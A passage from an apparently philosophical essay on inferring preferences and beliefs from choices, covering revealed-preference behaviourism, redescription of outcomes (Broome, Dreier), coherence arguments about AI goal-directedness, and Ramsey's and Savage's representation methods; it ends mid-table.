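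Vredenburgh argues in a 2023 paper that dispositions can also be causes. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods, which she presents with dogs and cats on a grid. Each animal stays put if at least a certain share of its neighbours are its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty cell that meets this threshold. When the two groups are about the same size, the animals end up in a random pattern if the threshold is below one third and in separate areas if it is above one third.

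The threshold describes only what the animals do. Some might dislike the other kind, while others might enjoy a mixed neighbourhood but not want to be greatly outnumbered. If the threshold is the same, the pattern will be too. Changing the threshold can change the pattern, so the dispositions help to cause the segregation, on the widely held view that an effect's causes are the things it depends on.

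An animal's disposition to move can help explain a segregated neighbourhood without circularity, because the two are different things. But Vredenburgh allows that dispositions may not explain individual choices well. If we ask why a dog moved on a particular turn, the answer that it moves whenever too few dogs are around it is correct but shallow, and we would learn more from its reasons.

### Preferences as states of mind

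Dietrich and List respond more directly, by rejecting the definition. They hold that a preference is a real mental state that helps to produce choices, so it can cause a choice without causing itself. They compare such states with electrons. In an earlier version of their paper, they point out that we see only the traces electrons leave, for example in a cloud chamber, yet hardly anyone doubts that electrons exist. The principle that we should not postulate unnecessary entities does not rule out preferences if the simplest well-confirmed theory needs them.

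They find a closer parallel in linguistics, where behaviourism lost its influence after Noam Chomsky criticised it in 1959. If children learned grammar purely by trial and error, they should make all sorts of mistakes, but they hardly ever make some of them. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition take this as evidence of innate structures they cannot observe.

These comparisons answer Sen's objection, but Robinson's could still apply. If an economist says only that coffee drinkers have an inner state that makes them take coffee, he has named a cause without telling us anything more about it. Physicists learn about electrons from many kinds of experiment whose results have to agree, and we likewise need several kinds of evidence for a preference. Dietrich and List cite John Harsanyi, who observed in 1955 that we have two indicators of what a situation is worth to someone, her choices and the satisfaction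 or dissatisfaction she expresses. If both suggest that she prefers coffee, we have evidence for that preference beyond the purchase it explains.

Guala finds this solution suspiciously simple. He agrees that economists could define mental states by the role they play in producing action, but he doesn't think this would settle their actual disagreement, which is over how much psychology to bring into the theory of choice.

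### Beck's case against the behavioural defences

Beck sides with the mentalists and argues that the recent defences of behaviourism fail. One supposed attraction of behaviourism is that it makes ascribing preferences safer, because if preferences just are choices, an observer doesn't have to infer anything hidden. Beck replies that this helps little if economists can't use the resulting preferences as they want to, for example to explain choices.

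Beck argues that functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal role, also has the generality that Thoma values in behaviourism. Different processes can play the same role in different agents, and an economist doesn't need to know which process is at work.

Thoma makes a further argument for behaviourism. She considers a woman who usually drinks coffee but has tea before an important meeting. We could call the whole process behind her choices her preference, but Thoma thinks that this would explain nothing more, and that we should therefore keep the simpler behavioural account. Beck accepts that a preference is a shallow explanation of a single choice. But he thinks this is true on any view of preference, and that economists are mostly interested in large sets of choices.

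Suppose we have seen this woman only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea accurately describes every choice we have seen, but it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, because it implies that a meeting would make no difference. Ascribing a utility function to her as a claim about what produces her choices rules out many processes that could have produced the same record. Beck argues that this is why it explains something, even though it leaves the details of the process open.

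This is a good reply to the charge of shallowness, but a behaviourist can make some use of it too. If preferences include the choices the woman would make on unobserved days, the function is also a false account of her dispositions. The example therefore counts more clearly against identifying preferences with past choices than against identifying them with dispositions.

Beck's most detailed argument concerns the interventionist theory of causation. On this theory, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must change X alone and cut it off from whatever normally determines it. Choices can cause other choices in this sense. If someone had blocked a cook's way to the gas tap, she would not have lit the stove. Behaviourists hope to show in the same way that preferences, even if they are only patterns of choice, cause choices.

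Beck tries this on two choices that expected utility theory connects. Someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer getting coffee if a coin lands heads to getting tea if it lands heads. Suppose we intervene on the first choice alone, for example by guiding her hand to the tea. Whatever made her want coffee is still there, so she will still choose the gamble on coffee. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever made her want coffee. The two choices therefore have a common cause, rather than the first causing the second. Beck thinks economists refer to this common cause when they explain choices by preferences.

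Vredenburgh's 2023 paper came out before Beck's but contains a possible answer to it. The interventions she describes change the agent's whole disposition, not just one choice, for example by rewarding certain behaviour or implanting a new desire. Guiding the agent's hand, as in Beck's example, leaves the disposition unchanged, so the example is no objection to her view. Beck anticipates this kind of answer, though, and asks how behaviourism would then differ from functionalism. If an intervention on a preference always changes whatever produces the choices, a behavioural preference looks much like a mental state.

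Vredenburgh replies that functionalism may be too broad, because it ascribes mental states to things that don't seem to have any, and that sometimes the explanation lies largely outside the agent. Herbert Simon described an ant that takes a winding path home across a beach, and suggested that the complexity is in the beach rather than the ant. A firm in a competitive market may be similar, since it has to pursue profit to survive, whatever its managers are like. These cases support behavioural explanations of some firms and markets, but they don't help much with one person's liking for coffee.

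Behaviourists could also say that a preference links a context to a choice, so that a change in the context causes a change in the choice. Beck tests this on an example from Guala. Tony gives nothing to the Christmas fair because he expects nobody else to give, and he regrets that it won't take place. Vince gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can say that Tony gives in contexts where he expects others to give, and that Vince never does. But the context now includes Tony's expectations, which are the kind of mental state that behaviourists wanted to avoid. Beck adds that Tony's regret is evidence that he would give if others did, even before anyone has seen him do so. This is easy to understand if the regret reflects what motivates him, and much harder if his preference is only a pattern in his behaviour.

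### When the inference is not circular

Beck rejects behaviourism, but he thinks economists can still use the methods of revealed-preference theory to infer preferences if they combine those methods with other evidence. Defining a preference by the choice it is supposed to explain makes the explanation circular, and Sen is right to object to this. His objection does not apply to an observer who infers a preference from some choices and tests it on others, whether the observer thinks of the preference as a disposition or as a state of mind.

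But the test works only if he keeps his other assumptions fixed. Suppose that on Monday he sees the woman at the two doors take coffee, concludes that she likes it better than tea, and predicts that she will take it again on Tuesday. When she takes tea, his prediction fails, so his conclusion had content. He may now blame a change of taste, a false belief or a slip. Any of these could be true, but he needs evidence other than her taking tea. If he is willing to make such an excuse after every failure, premise 3 applies to him again, because he could have explained anything she did. He could also say that coffee on a Tuesday is a different option from coffee on a Monday, but then his prediction would not have been about the choice she made.

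## How the description of the options decides what the agent is found to want

When a person's choices look inconsistent, an observer can always say that her options were different from the ones he had in mind. Sometimes he will be right. But if he is free to say this whenever he likes, he can make any behaviour consistent, and the utility function he infers will depend more on how he described the options than on what she did.

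### How to remove a cycle

Suppose someone takes A when she can have A or B, B when she can have B or C, and C when she can have C or A. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function over A, B and C fits them.

The observer can get round this by describing each outcome partly by what else was available. Philosophers call this kind of redescription reindividuation.

| She can have | Outcome with utility 1 | Outcome with utility 0 |
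|---|---|---|
| A or B | A when B was available | B when A was available |
| B or C | B when C was available | C when B was available |
| C or A | C when A was available | A when C was available |

Each of the six outcomes now appears in only one choice, so the choices can't form a cycle. The same is true for any list of choices between pairs. Ten drinks form 45 pairs, which gives 90 outcomes such as "coffee when tea was available". The observer can fit whatever she does by assigning a value of 1 to the outcome she picks from each pair and 0 to the other.

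Splitting a single outcome in two is often enough to remove a cycle. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) ranks "A when B was available" first, then B, then C, then "A when C was available". This ranking fits all three choices of A over B, B over C, and C over A. It looks much more like an ordinary preference than the table does, but the same kind of split would remove any other cycle of three.

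### Sen's guest and the last apple

Redescribing the options is often the right response when an agent's choices look inconsistent. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple. She takes one if there are two in the basket, but takes nothing if there is only one, because it would be rude to take the last apple.

The guest's choices violate what economists call property α, which requires that someone who chooses an option from a set also choose it from any subset that contains it. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, calls this the weakest of the classic conditions on choice functions and finds it hard to resist as a standard of rationality. Her choices satisfy the condition if "the last apple" and "an apple when another is left" count as different outcomes. She then ranks an apple when another is left above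 taking nothing, and taking nothing above the last apple, which is also a believable account of what she wants.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives an example in which a guest's choices form a cycle. The guest takes one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one.

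But good manners are only one possible reason for such choices. Baccelli examines two more of Sen's cases with the same structure as the last apple. In one, a man who could eat well chooses to fast. If there is only a little food, he eats it, because going without would no longer be much of a fast. Baccelli suggests that this man cares which menu he chooses from. He would rather have plenty of food available and refuse it, and his choices between menus satisfy property α.

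In the other case, a man accepts an invitation to tea from someone he barely knows, but stays at home if the invitation is to tea or cocaine. He has learned something about his host, so his beliefs have changed, but his tastes may be the same as before. Baccelli points out that if the man had heard about the cocaine first, he would probably also have refused a later invitation to tea alone, and there would have been no violation.

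An observer who sees only the choices can't tell which of these explanations is right, and each requires describing the options differently. If manners explain the guest's choices, she should take the only apple in the basket once she knows there is a crate of apples in the kitchen.

### Coffee on ordinary days, tea before meetings

Thoma's example of a coffee drinker shows how much the goals an observer infers depend on how the options are described. Suppose the drinker has coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, when she has an important meeting. Next week the meeting moves to Thursday. The table gives four ways the observer could describe her options after the first two mornings.

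| Description of an outcome | What she seems to want | Next Tuesday, no meeting | Next Thursday, meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | Either drink equally | Either | Either |
| Drink and weekday | Coffee on Mondays, tea on Tuesdays | Tea | No forecast |
| Drink and whether she has a meeting | Tea before meetings, otherwise coffee | Coffee | Tea |
| Drink and date | Coffee on one date, tea on another | No forecast | No forecast |

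The observer can't always ask her which description is right. Beck reports that Thoma thinks a consistent preference has to distinguish every combination of circumstances that could affect the agent's choice, while the desires we normally cite are much less specific. On a morning without a meeting, the woman may think only that she likes the taste of coffee. She doesn't need to have formed a preference for coffee on days without important meetings, even though a meeting would have changed her choice. So when the observer writes "before a meeting" into the options, he is usually guessing what matters to her, and she may never have thought of it in those terms.

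### A utility function for every policy

The same method can turn any policy into the pursuit of a goal. Let h be a history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let a be an action it could take next. Let π be its policy, so that π(h) is the action it takes after h. We define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise,

and add up these numbers over time.

Every policy π maximises its own version of this function. If the agent acts T times and follows π, it gets 1 each time, for a total of T. No policy can do better, because no action brings more than 1. Following π brings T however the world responds, so the expected total is also T, whatever the agent's credences. A policy with any chance of departing from π has a lower expected total.

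The proof needs a small change if the agent's actions can affect how long it keeps acting. Suppose π has the agent switch itself off with its third action, for a total of 3 points. Another policy could skip the switch-off, missing one point, and then follow π for seven more actions, for a total of 9. We can prevent this by giving 0 to every action after the first departure from π, so that the other policy scores only 2. If π sometimes chooses by tossing a coin, we can give 1 to every action it might take. π is still among the best policies, but so is one that always takes the action π assigns to heads.

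The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this construction in 2018 to argue that a system can count as maximising expected utility without having a goal in any ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that whole history above all others. This is true even of a robot that twitches because its motors are wired to a random number generator.

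The function is useless for prediction because nobody can write down its value for a history without already knowing what the agent does after that history. For the woman at the two doors, 32 weekly policies fit her choices on Monday and Tuesday. Each policy has its own function, and half of the policies have her go left on Wednesday and half right. The functions that economists construct from purchases are more informative. In the example with two purchases, they ruled out two fifths of the next budget line. They could do this because the economist had decided in advance that a packet of coffee was the same good on both occasions.

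Expected utility theory has further axioms about gambles, but according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021), Konrad Grabiszewski proved in 2016 that these add little on their own. In Leonard Savage's standard version of the theory, an option assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Suppose an agent's preferences over a finite set of such options are complete, transitive and monotone, which roughly means that improving an option's outcomes never makes the option worse. Then the agent always maximises expected utility under some other set of states, even if it violates the theory under the original description. Blume and colleagues conclude that the theory gets its empirical content from what the states and outcomes mean.

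### Broome's argument

The philosopher John Broome used redescription to argue against moderate Humeanism, a popular view of rationality named after David Hume, in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993). Moderate Humeans think that preferences are irrational only if they conflict with each other or rest on false beliefs. Extreme Humeans think that any pattern of preferences is rational.

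Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home to avoid the mountains would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains would make him look cultured. These preferences form a cycle, but it disappears if staying at home as a coward and staying at home otherwise count as different outcomes. Maurice then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward last.

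Broome's argument, as Mamou reconstructs it, goes roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, and we can make his preferences transitive by redescribing the outcomes.
3. If we may redescribe outcomes however we like, we can do this for any preferences, and transitivity forbids nothing.
4. So we need a rule. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could distinguish them anyway, but require people to be indifferent between them unless they differ in such a way.
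5. Both rules treat some preferences as irrational in themselves, which moderate Humeans say no preference can be.

Broome concludes that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Broome's subject is rationality, but an observer who wants to infer Maurice's goals has a similar problem. The observer has to decide whether cowardice makes a difference to the outcome before saying which utility function fits Maurice's choices. If the only way to decide is to judge which differences it is reasonable to care about, the observer has settled part of what Maurice wants before looking at his behaviour. I know of no better argument that an observer must fix the goal a priori.

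Broome's rule is also hard to apply, because it counts a difference between two outcomes only if the difference makes one of them better. In Filipović's version of Maurice's story, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to the mountains. Whether this makes staying at home a worse outcome depends on whether the feeling is a good enough reason to distinguish two ways of staying at home, which the rule was meant to settle.

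Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who says he cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Treating "Fiat when the alternative was Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative was Volkswagen" as different options would make his preferences transitive too. A good rule should presumably allow this kind of redescription for Maurice but not for Herb.

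### Asking about choices nobody can face

James Dreier replied to Broome in 1996 that transitivity still rules something out after the redescription. Maurice now ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he must rank staying at home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because turning down mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly. But he can imagine it and say which he would prefer. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive. The redescription also doesn't excuse the cycle if he had overlooked it or doesn't care what he turns down.

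Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer any kind of staying at home to mountaineering, so she seems to fail Dreier's test although her preferences make sense. This objection works only if the test has to split "home". If we split "Rome" instead, the test is whether she prefers Rome, when the alternative was mountaineering, to staying at home, and she may well. But an observer must know her reasons to tell which outcome to split.

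Filipović raises a more serious objection, which is that Herb can also pass the test, since he may sincerely prefer Fiat-when-the-alternative-was-Renault to Volkswagen. This is a problem for Dreier's theory of rationality, because the test allows preferences that still look circular. It matters less for inferring Herb's goals, because his answers would be evidence that he cares about more than returns, even if he says otherwise.

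Dreier's test relies on what people say, but some behaviour is also relevant evidence. Baccelli's idea of choosing between menus suggests an experiment. Suppose Maurice can arrange in advance whether his friends will invite him to the mountains. If he likes staying at home best but hates looking like a coward, he should try to avoid the invitation, unless he thinks this is cowardly too. If he has overlooked the cycle, he has no such reason to avoid the invitation. The experiment isn't conclusive, because a stubborn observer could redescribe Maurice's choice of menu in the same way as his other choices.

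### Taking the description as given

Mamou thinks Broome expects too much of decision theory. On his view, anyone who applies the theory assumes that the description of the problem includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball, for example, the outcomes are sums of money, so we assume that the agent doesn't also enjoy looking at red balls. Maurice can describe his options as home, Rome and the mountains, or he can distinguish two ways of staying at home, but he can't claim that both descriptions contain everything relevant. Decision theory can be used to assess his preferences under either description, but choosing between them requires a separate theory of representation.

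This may protect the moderate Humean, at least within decision theory. It doesn't help an observer, who can't start from a description that includes everything the agent cares about, because that is a large part of what he is trying to find out. Filipović adds that Herb could honestly say that the alternative to Fiat matters to him, so his cycle wouldn't count as irrational if the options were described by his own concerns. If the separate theory excluded some of those concerns, there would have to be a reason why they don't count, which would return us to Broome's position.

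Mamou also considers whether Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is the average of the values of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probability, so splitting it into finer cases doesn't change its value. Suppose staying at home is worth 10 to Maurice without cowardice and 0 with it, while Rome is worth 6 and mountaineering 4. If he thinks the two ways of staying at home are equally likely, "home" is worth 5. But whenever he chooses, he knows what the alternative is, so staying at home is worth either 10 or 0 to him. Jeffrey's formula relates the coarse description to the fine one, but it doesn't show whether cowardice matters to Maurice.

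Roberto Fumagalli also defended decision theory against the charge of triviality in 2020, but Filipović sees little difference between Fumagalli's answers for normative decision theory and those of Broome and Mamou. Filipović would stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains. An observer could use this idea, for instance by assuming that only returns matter when people buy shares. He would be relying on what he knows about investors in general, which may be good evidence, but he would still be assuming something about Herb's goals.

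### Letting prediction choose the description

An observer who isn't trying to judge anyone's rationality can limit redescription another way, by distinguishing outcomes only when this helps him predict choices he hasn't yet seen. When the coffee drinker's meeting moves to Thursday, she has coffee on Tuesday and tea on Thursday. Describing her options by meeting predicts both choices. Describing them by weekday gets Tuesday wrong, and describing them by date gives no prediction.

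The observer can apply this rule without deciding whether it is reasonable to want tea before meetings. It would work just as well for someone who drank tea only under a full moon. Broome's argument therefore shows that behaviour can't settle how to describe the options without some further rule, but that rule can be a preference for descriptions that apply to many occasions and keep yielding correct predictions, rather than a judgement about what is reasonable to want.

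However, the observer has to settle on a description before he sees the new choices, and he has to start from a list of features to try. "Tuesday" and "meeting" fitted the agent's choices equally well until the meeting moved to another day, and there are always other features that have so far occurred together.

Even a feature that predicts well may not be part of the goal. If the woman takes whichever tin is at the front of the cupboard, the tins' position will predict her choices, but she may not care about it. She may just be half asleep, which is a fact about her planner. Herb's case is less clear. If he keeps repeating the same circular choices, "Fiat when the alternative was Renault" will predict his next choice between those two shares. It will not help predict his choices about Toyota shares, or among all three of the original companies. A liking for high returns, however, would apply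 to any share whose returns he could estimate.

Blume and colleagues go further and derive the description from the agent's choices. Their agent chooses between simple instructions such as "if the economy will be strong next year, buy shares, otherwise buy bonds". They prove that if its preferences over such instructions satisfy certain axioms, one can construct states and outcomes, as well as credences and utilities, under which it maximises expected utility.

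This is useful when the agent and the observer understand the same words differently. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Mamou discusses, people choose between programmes to fight a disease that is expected to kill 600. Most prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die, although the two pairs of programmes have the same results. Blume and colleagues can represent such people without calling them inconsistent, because they allow that descriptions the observer treats as equivalent may not be equivalent for the people choosing. They warn that tests of rationality should not be tests of "agreement with the experimenter's view of the world". However, many different sets of states and outcomes fit the same preferences, so they propose adding further axioms,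 which evidence could refute, to get sharper predictions.

### Whether a capable agent must maximise expected utility

Redescription also affects a well-known argument about advanced AI. Someone who has the cyclic preferences from the start of this section and owns A will pay a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She then has A again and three pennies less. According to the argument, anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is open to a series of trades like this, which guarantees the loss of something they value. The conclusion is that highly capable systems will avoid such losses and so will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

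The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in 2023 that this argument fails, though he thinks its failure points to more plausible arguments. He also suggests that a formal model of how a system makes decisions may sometimes matter less than what goals, if any, the system is likely to develop.

The construction U(h, a) supports this shift of attention. Some utility function fits the behaviour of every system, including the twitching robot, so knowing that one fits doesn't help us predict what a system will do. To conclude that a system pursues results in the world, we need a premise about what its utility function can depend on. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed agents as ones that consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The robot doesn't do this, even though it perfectly maximises a utility function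 over histories.

The idea of a guaranteed loss has the same gap. AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has exploited a customer in this way, and the customer not minding. She paid for a round trip and ended up where she started with less money, but she wanted the trip. To call her exploited, the observer has to assume that only her final position matters to her and that she wants to keep her money. Without the second assumption, her behaviour would also fit a utility function that gives higher numbers to having fewer pennies.

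Grace nevertheless argues, against Shah, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force is plausible for an agent that already cares about results to some extent, since spending resources only to end up where it started would make those results harder to achieve. There may also be good reasons to expect AI systems to care about results. If developers train a system by scoring what it achieves, wasting resources in this way will tend to lower its score, and training will discourage it. But this evidence comes from how the system was trained, and an observer could not have got it from the consistency of the system's choices.

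## Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

An observer who has described the outcomes correctly still has to know which one the agent expected. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. If we conclude that she likes wasabi by the spoonful, we will probably be wrong about what she does at her next meal.

### The argument from belief

A diner who orders falafel because it is vegetarian would stop ordering it if she came to think that it contained meat, but she would want vegetarian food as much as before. Beck takes this case from Thoma and uses it to present what he calls the argument from belief, which he traces to the philosophers Alexander Rosenberg (1992) and Daniel Hausman (2000). The argument is that the same choice can come from different preferences combined with different beliefs, and that a change of belief can change what someone chooses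 while her preferences stay the same. A record of her choices is therefore not enough to tell us her preferences, as it would be if preferences were simply patterns of choice.

Beck adds that many economic models contain both a utility function and a credence function. In such models, the utility function alone is not enough to predict what the agent will choose, which is odd if that function only summarises choices.

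Thoma replies that economists need beliefs only to describe the options. Sam believed she was taking avocado cream, so she chose avocado cream, and her preference can still be a pattern in choices described this way. Thoma says the description must fit the agent's beliefs about what her actions are and what they lead to, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other. It must also include a feature if believing it was present, rather than absent, would change her choice in some situation. Sam would have refused the spoonful if she had believed it was wasabi, so the description must include the flavour, but probably not the colour of the spoon.

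Beck asks why a description should include exactly these features. The obvious explanation is that a feature changes Sam's choice because she cares about it. If so, Thoma's condition requires the same information as Fumagalli's rule, which includes a feature if the agent's preferences track it. In Beck's view, the two proposals differ only in wording, and the description already contains information about Sam's motives.

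Thoma could reply that her condition doesn't mention motives. We change what Sam believes about the bowl and see whether Sam chooses differently. This may be enough to defend Thoma's definition of preference, but an observer applying it has to know when Sam's beliefs have changed. If he labels the bowl "wasabi" and Sam still eats from it, she may like wasabi or may not have noticed the label.

Hausman objects that Thoma's proposal makes choices unobservable. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi without knowing what it is and another diner does so knowingly, their behaviour looks the same, but on Thoma's account they have made different choices. Hausman also doubts that past choices alone are a good guide to future ones. Someone's vote between two candidates helps us predict her vote between two others only if we can infer from it which policies or personalities she likes. Her preferences about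 who wins explain her vote, even though no single voter chooses the winner.

Hausman thinks that a preference is a mental ranking that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant. In 2023 he replied to Thoma's point that people rarely form preferences as specific as decision theory requires, saying that the theory idealises and that this can be justified for a particular prediction or explanation. Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, agrees, but sees no guarantee that the description that best fits people's choices will also match their thoughts. She would first describe the options in whatever way captures the pattern in their choices, for example by finding which features of a basket of goods make people more likely to buy it. She would then ask which mental states explain the pattern, and she expects most of them to concern single features rather than whole baskets.

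An observer who already knew an agent's beliefs could infer what it wants from its behaviour without settling what preferences are. But we often work out what people believe from what they do and what we think they want. If we know that Sam hates wasabi, for example, her eating it is good evidence that she mistook it for something else.

### One choice and two unknowns

At the two doors, let coffee have utility 1, no drink 0, and tea some number t in between. The woman is sure there is tea behind the right door and has credence c that there is coffee behind the left one. The left door then has expected utility c and the right door t. If she maximises expected utility and goes right, the observer learns that c is no greater than t.

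If he already knows that tea is worth t = 0.8 to her, he can conclude that her credence c in finding coffee is at most 0.8. If he knows instead that c is 0.3, he can conclude that t is at least 0.3. If he knows neither, she may be almost certain of finding coffee and like tea nearly as much (c = 0.9, t = 0.95), or she may think she is unlikely to find coffee and care little for tea (c = 0.1, t = 0.2).

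### Ramsey's method

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed a way to find both what an agent wants and what it believes. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs his method. Ramsey thought we should measure the strength of a belief by how far we would act on it, not by how it feels, because we often feel nothing about the things we are surest of. The established method was to offer people bets for money, but Ramsey thought this inexact. An extra pound may be worth less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy or dislike betting, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's opinion.

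Ramsey used bets whose prizes could be anything the agent cares about. Write [X if P, Y if not] for the prospect of getting X if P is true and Y if it is false. He assumed that its utility is

v[X if P, Y if not] = b × v(X and P) + (1 − b) × v(Y and not P),

where v is the agent's utility function and b is her credence in P.

His method starts with an **ethically neutral** proposition, which is one whose truth makes no difference to how much the agent values anything else. For every other proposition Q, she is indifferent between Q with P, Q without P, and Q on its own. The result of a coin toss might be an example. Suppose she prefers coffee to no drink, but is indifferent between [coffee if heads, nothing if tails] and [nothing if heads, coffee if tails]. Since heads is ethically neutral, the formula gives

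b × v(coffee) + (1 − b) × v(nothing) = b × v(nothing) + (1 − b) × v(coffee),

which simplifies to (2b − 1) × (v(coffee) − v(nothing)) = 0. The two drinks have different utilities, so b must be ½. The observer now has an even bet, and he found it without knowing how much she likes coffee.

An observer can use even bets to compare the gaps between an agent's utilities. If v is her utility function, she prefers [A if heads, D if tails] to [B if heads, C if tails] exactly when v(A) + v(D) > v(B) + v(C), or equivalently, v(A) − v(B) > v(C) − v(D). For example, if she prefers tea for certain to an even bet on coffee or nothing, then the gap in utility between nothing and tea is bigger for her than the gap between tea and coffee.

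The observer can then build a scale. He gives coffee 1 and no drink 0, and looks for something the agent likes exactly as much as an even bet between them. If that is cocoa, it gets 0.5. If she likes juice exactly as much as an even bet between cocoa and coffee, juice gets 0.75. She prefers tea to juice, but prefers an even bet between juice and coffee to tea, so tea lies between 0.75 and 0.875. By repeatedly halving the interval, the observer can get as close as he likes to tea's value of 0.8. This works only if there is always something she values at the midpoint, which Ramsey's axioms assume.

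Finally, the observer can use the scale to find her other credences. To measure her credence that the coffee pot is full, he offers her [coffee if it is full, nothing if not] and looks for something that she likes just as much. Rearranging the formula gives

b = (v(S) − v(Y)) / (v(X) − v(Y)),

where S is the thing she likes as much as the bet, and X and Y are the two prizes. If S has utility 0.3, her credence is (0.3 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.3. Ramsey had to assume that she would reveal the same credence whichever prizes the observer used.

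### What Ramsey had to assume about her values

Ramsey's method depends on the formula for expected utility, so it assumes a planner. Bradley doesn't think this assumes what the method set out to show, because Ramsey wanted to measure beliefs given a theory of action, not to prove the theory. A thermometer likewise relies on a theory of how liquids expand. But if the agent makes a mistake or follows another rule, the scale will be wrong, and the method doesn't correct for this.

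Calling an event ethically neutral makes a claim about what the agent values. Suppose the observer offers her bets on whether her team wins tonight instead of on a coin toss. Coffee is worth 3 to her after a win and 1 after a defeat, having no drink is worth 0 in either case, and her credence in a win is ¼. A bet that gives her coffee if the team wins is then worth ¼ × 3 = ¾, and one that gives her coffee if it loses is worth ¾ × 1 = ¾. She is indifferent between the two bets, so an observer who assumes the result is ethically neutral infers that her credence in a win is ½ instead of ¼.

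He can avoid the mistake if he knows that she cares about football, but then he has to know something about her goals before he can measure them. This is a weak assumption, because it concerns one thing she doesn't care about and leaves open what she does want. Bradley considers it modest, and is willing to treat a dust storm on Mars as neutral for most earthly purposes. He admits that no proposition is neutral with respect to every prospect, because once someone has promised her coffee if the coin lands heads, she has a reason to care about heads. He therefore requires only that the coin makes no difference to how she values other propositions, and leaves bets out of the definition. Elliott (2017) thinks there are good reasons to doubt that any ethically neutral propositions exist, and in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* proves Ramsey-style theorems that don't need them.

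The observer can't easily test for neutrality by watching what she does, either. He would have to find out whether she prefers coffee and a win to coffee and a defeat, and nobody can offer her that choice. Richard Jeffrey raised a related objection to Ramsey's bets, some of which have prizes such as sunshine tomorrow if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails. To make someone take this offer seriously, we would have to convince her that we control the weather, which would change the beliefs we wanted to measure.

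Bradley proposes asking the agent which of the possibilities she would prefer to be true. She doesn't have to estimate her own credences, which Ramsey thought people couldn't do reliably, but she does have to reflect on her preferences and report them. Bradley notes that a method using only choices would work for earthworms as well as for philosophers. His version saves Ramsey's method by adding evidence other than choice, so it needs an agent who can understand the question and will answer honestly.

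### Savage's theorem

Most decision theorists follow Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) rather than Ramsey. The agent ranks options whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, such as "coffee if the meeting takes place, tea if it is cancelled". Savage's axioms require, among other things, that:

- she can compare any two options, and her ranking is transitive;
- if two options have the same outcome in some states, her ranking of them depends only on the other states (the sure-thing principle);
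- she ranks the outcomes in the same order whichever state obtains;
- if she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do so for any prize.

Further axioms ensure that she isn't indifferent between everything and that the states can be divided finely enough to give exact numbers. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy all the axioms, exactly one probability function and one utility function, apart from the choice of scale, together give expected utilities that match her ranking. This seems to give the observer what he needs, since he can derive both her credences and her utilities from her preferences alone.

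Bradley finds Savage's axioms more convincing than Ramsey's as rules for rational people. Someone could accept the sure-thing principle, for instance, without having heard of expected utility. But Savage's proof also assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Bradley's counterexample is hot chocolate, which is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot summer's day. Making the weather part of the outcome would conflict with another of Savage's assumptions, that any outcome can occur in any state. There would have to be an option that brings hot chocolate on a cold evening during a heatwave.

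### The same choices from different credences

Besides excluding hot chocolate, the assumption that utilities don't depend on the state is the reason Savage's theorem gives only one answer. Suppose the woman is choosing between drinks for tomorrow, when her meeting may or may not take place. Without the assumption, at least two accounts of her predict the same choices. On the first, she has credence ½ in each possibility, and her utilities u are 1 for coffee, 0.8 for tea and 0 for no drink, whether or not there is a meeting. On the second, she has credence ¼ that the meeting will take place and ¾ that it won't, and each option is worth 2u to her if there is a meeting and ⅔u if there isn't.

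| Option | Credences ½ and ½, utility u in both states | Credences ¼ and ¾, utilities 2u and ⅔u |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee if there is a meeting, otherwise nothing | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ¼ × 2 = 0.5 |
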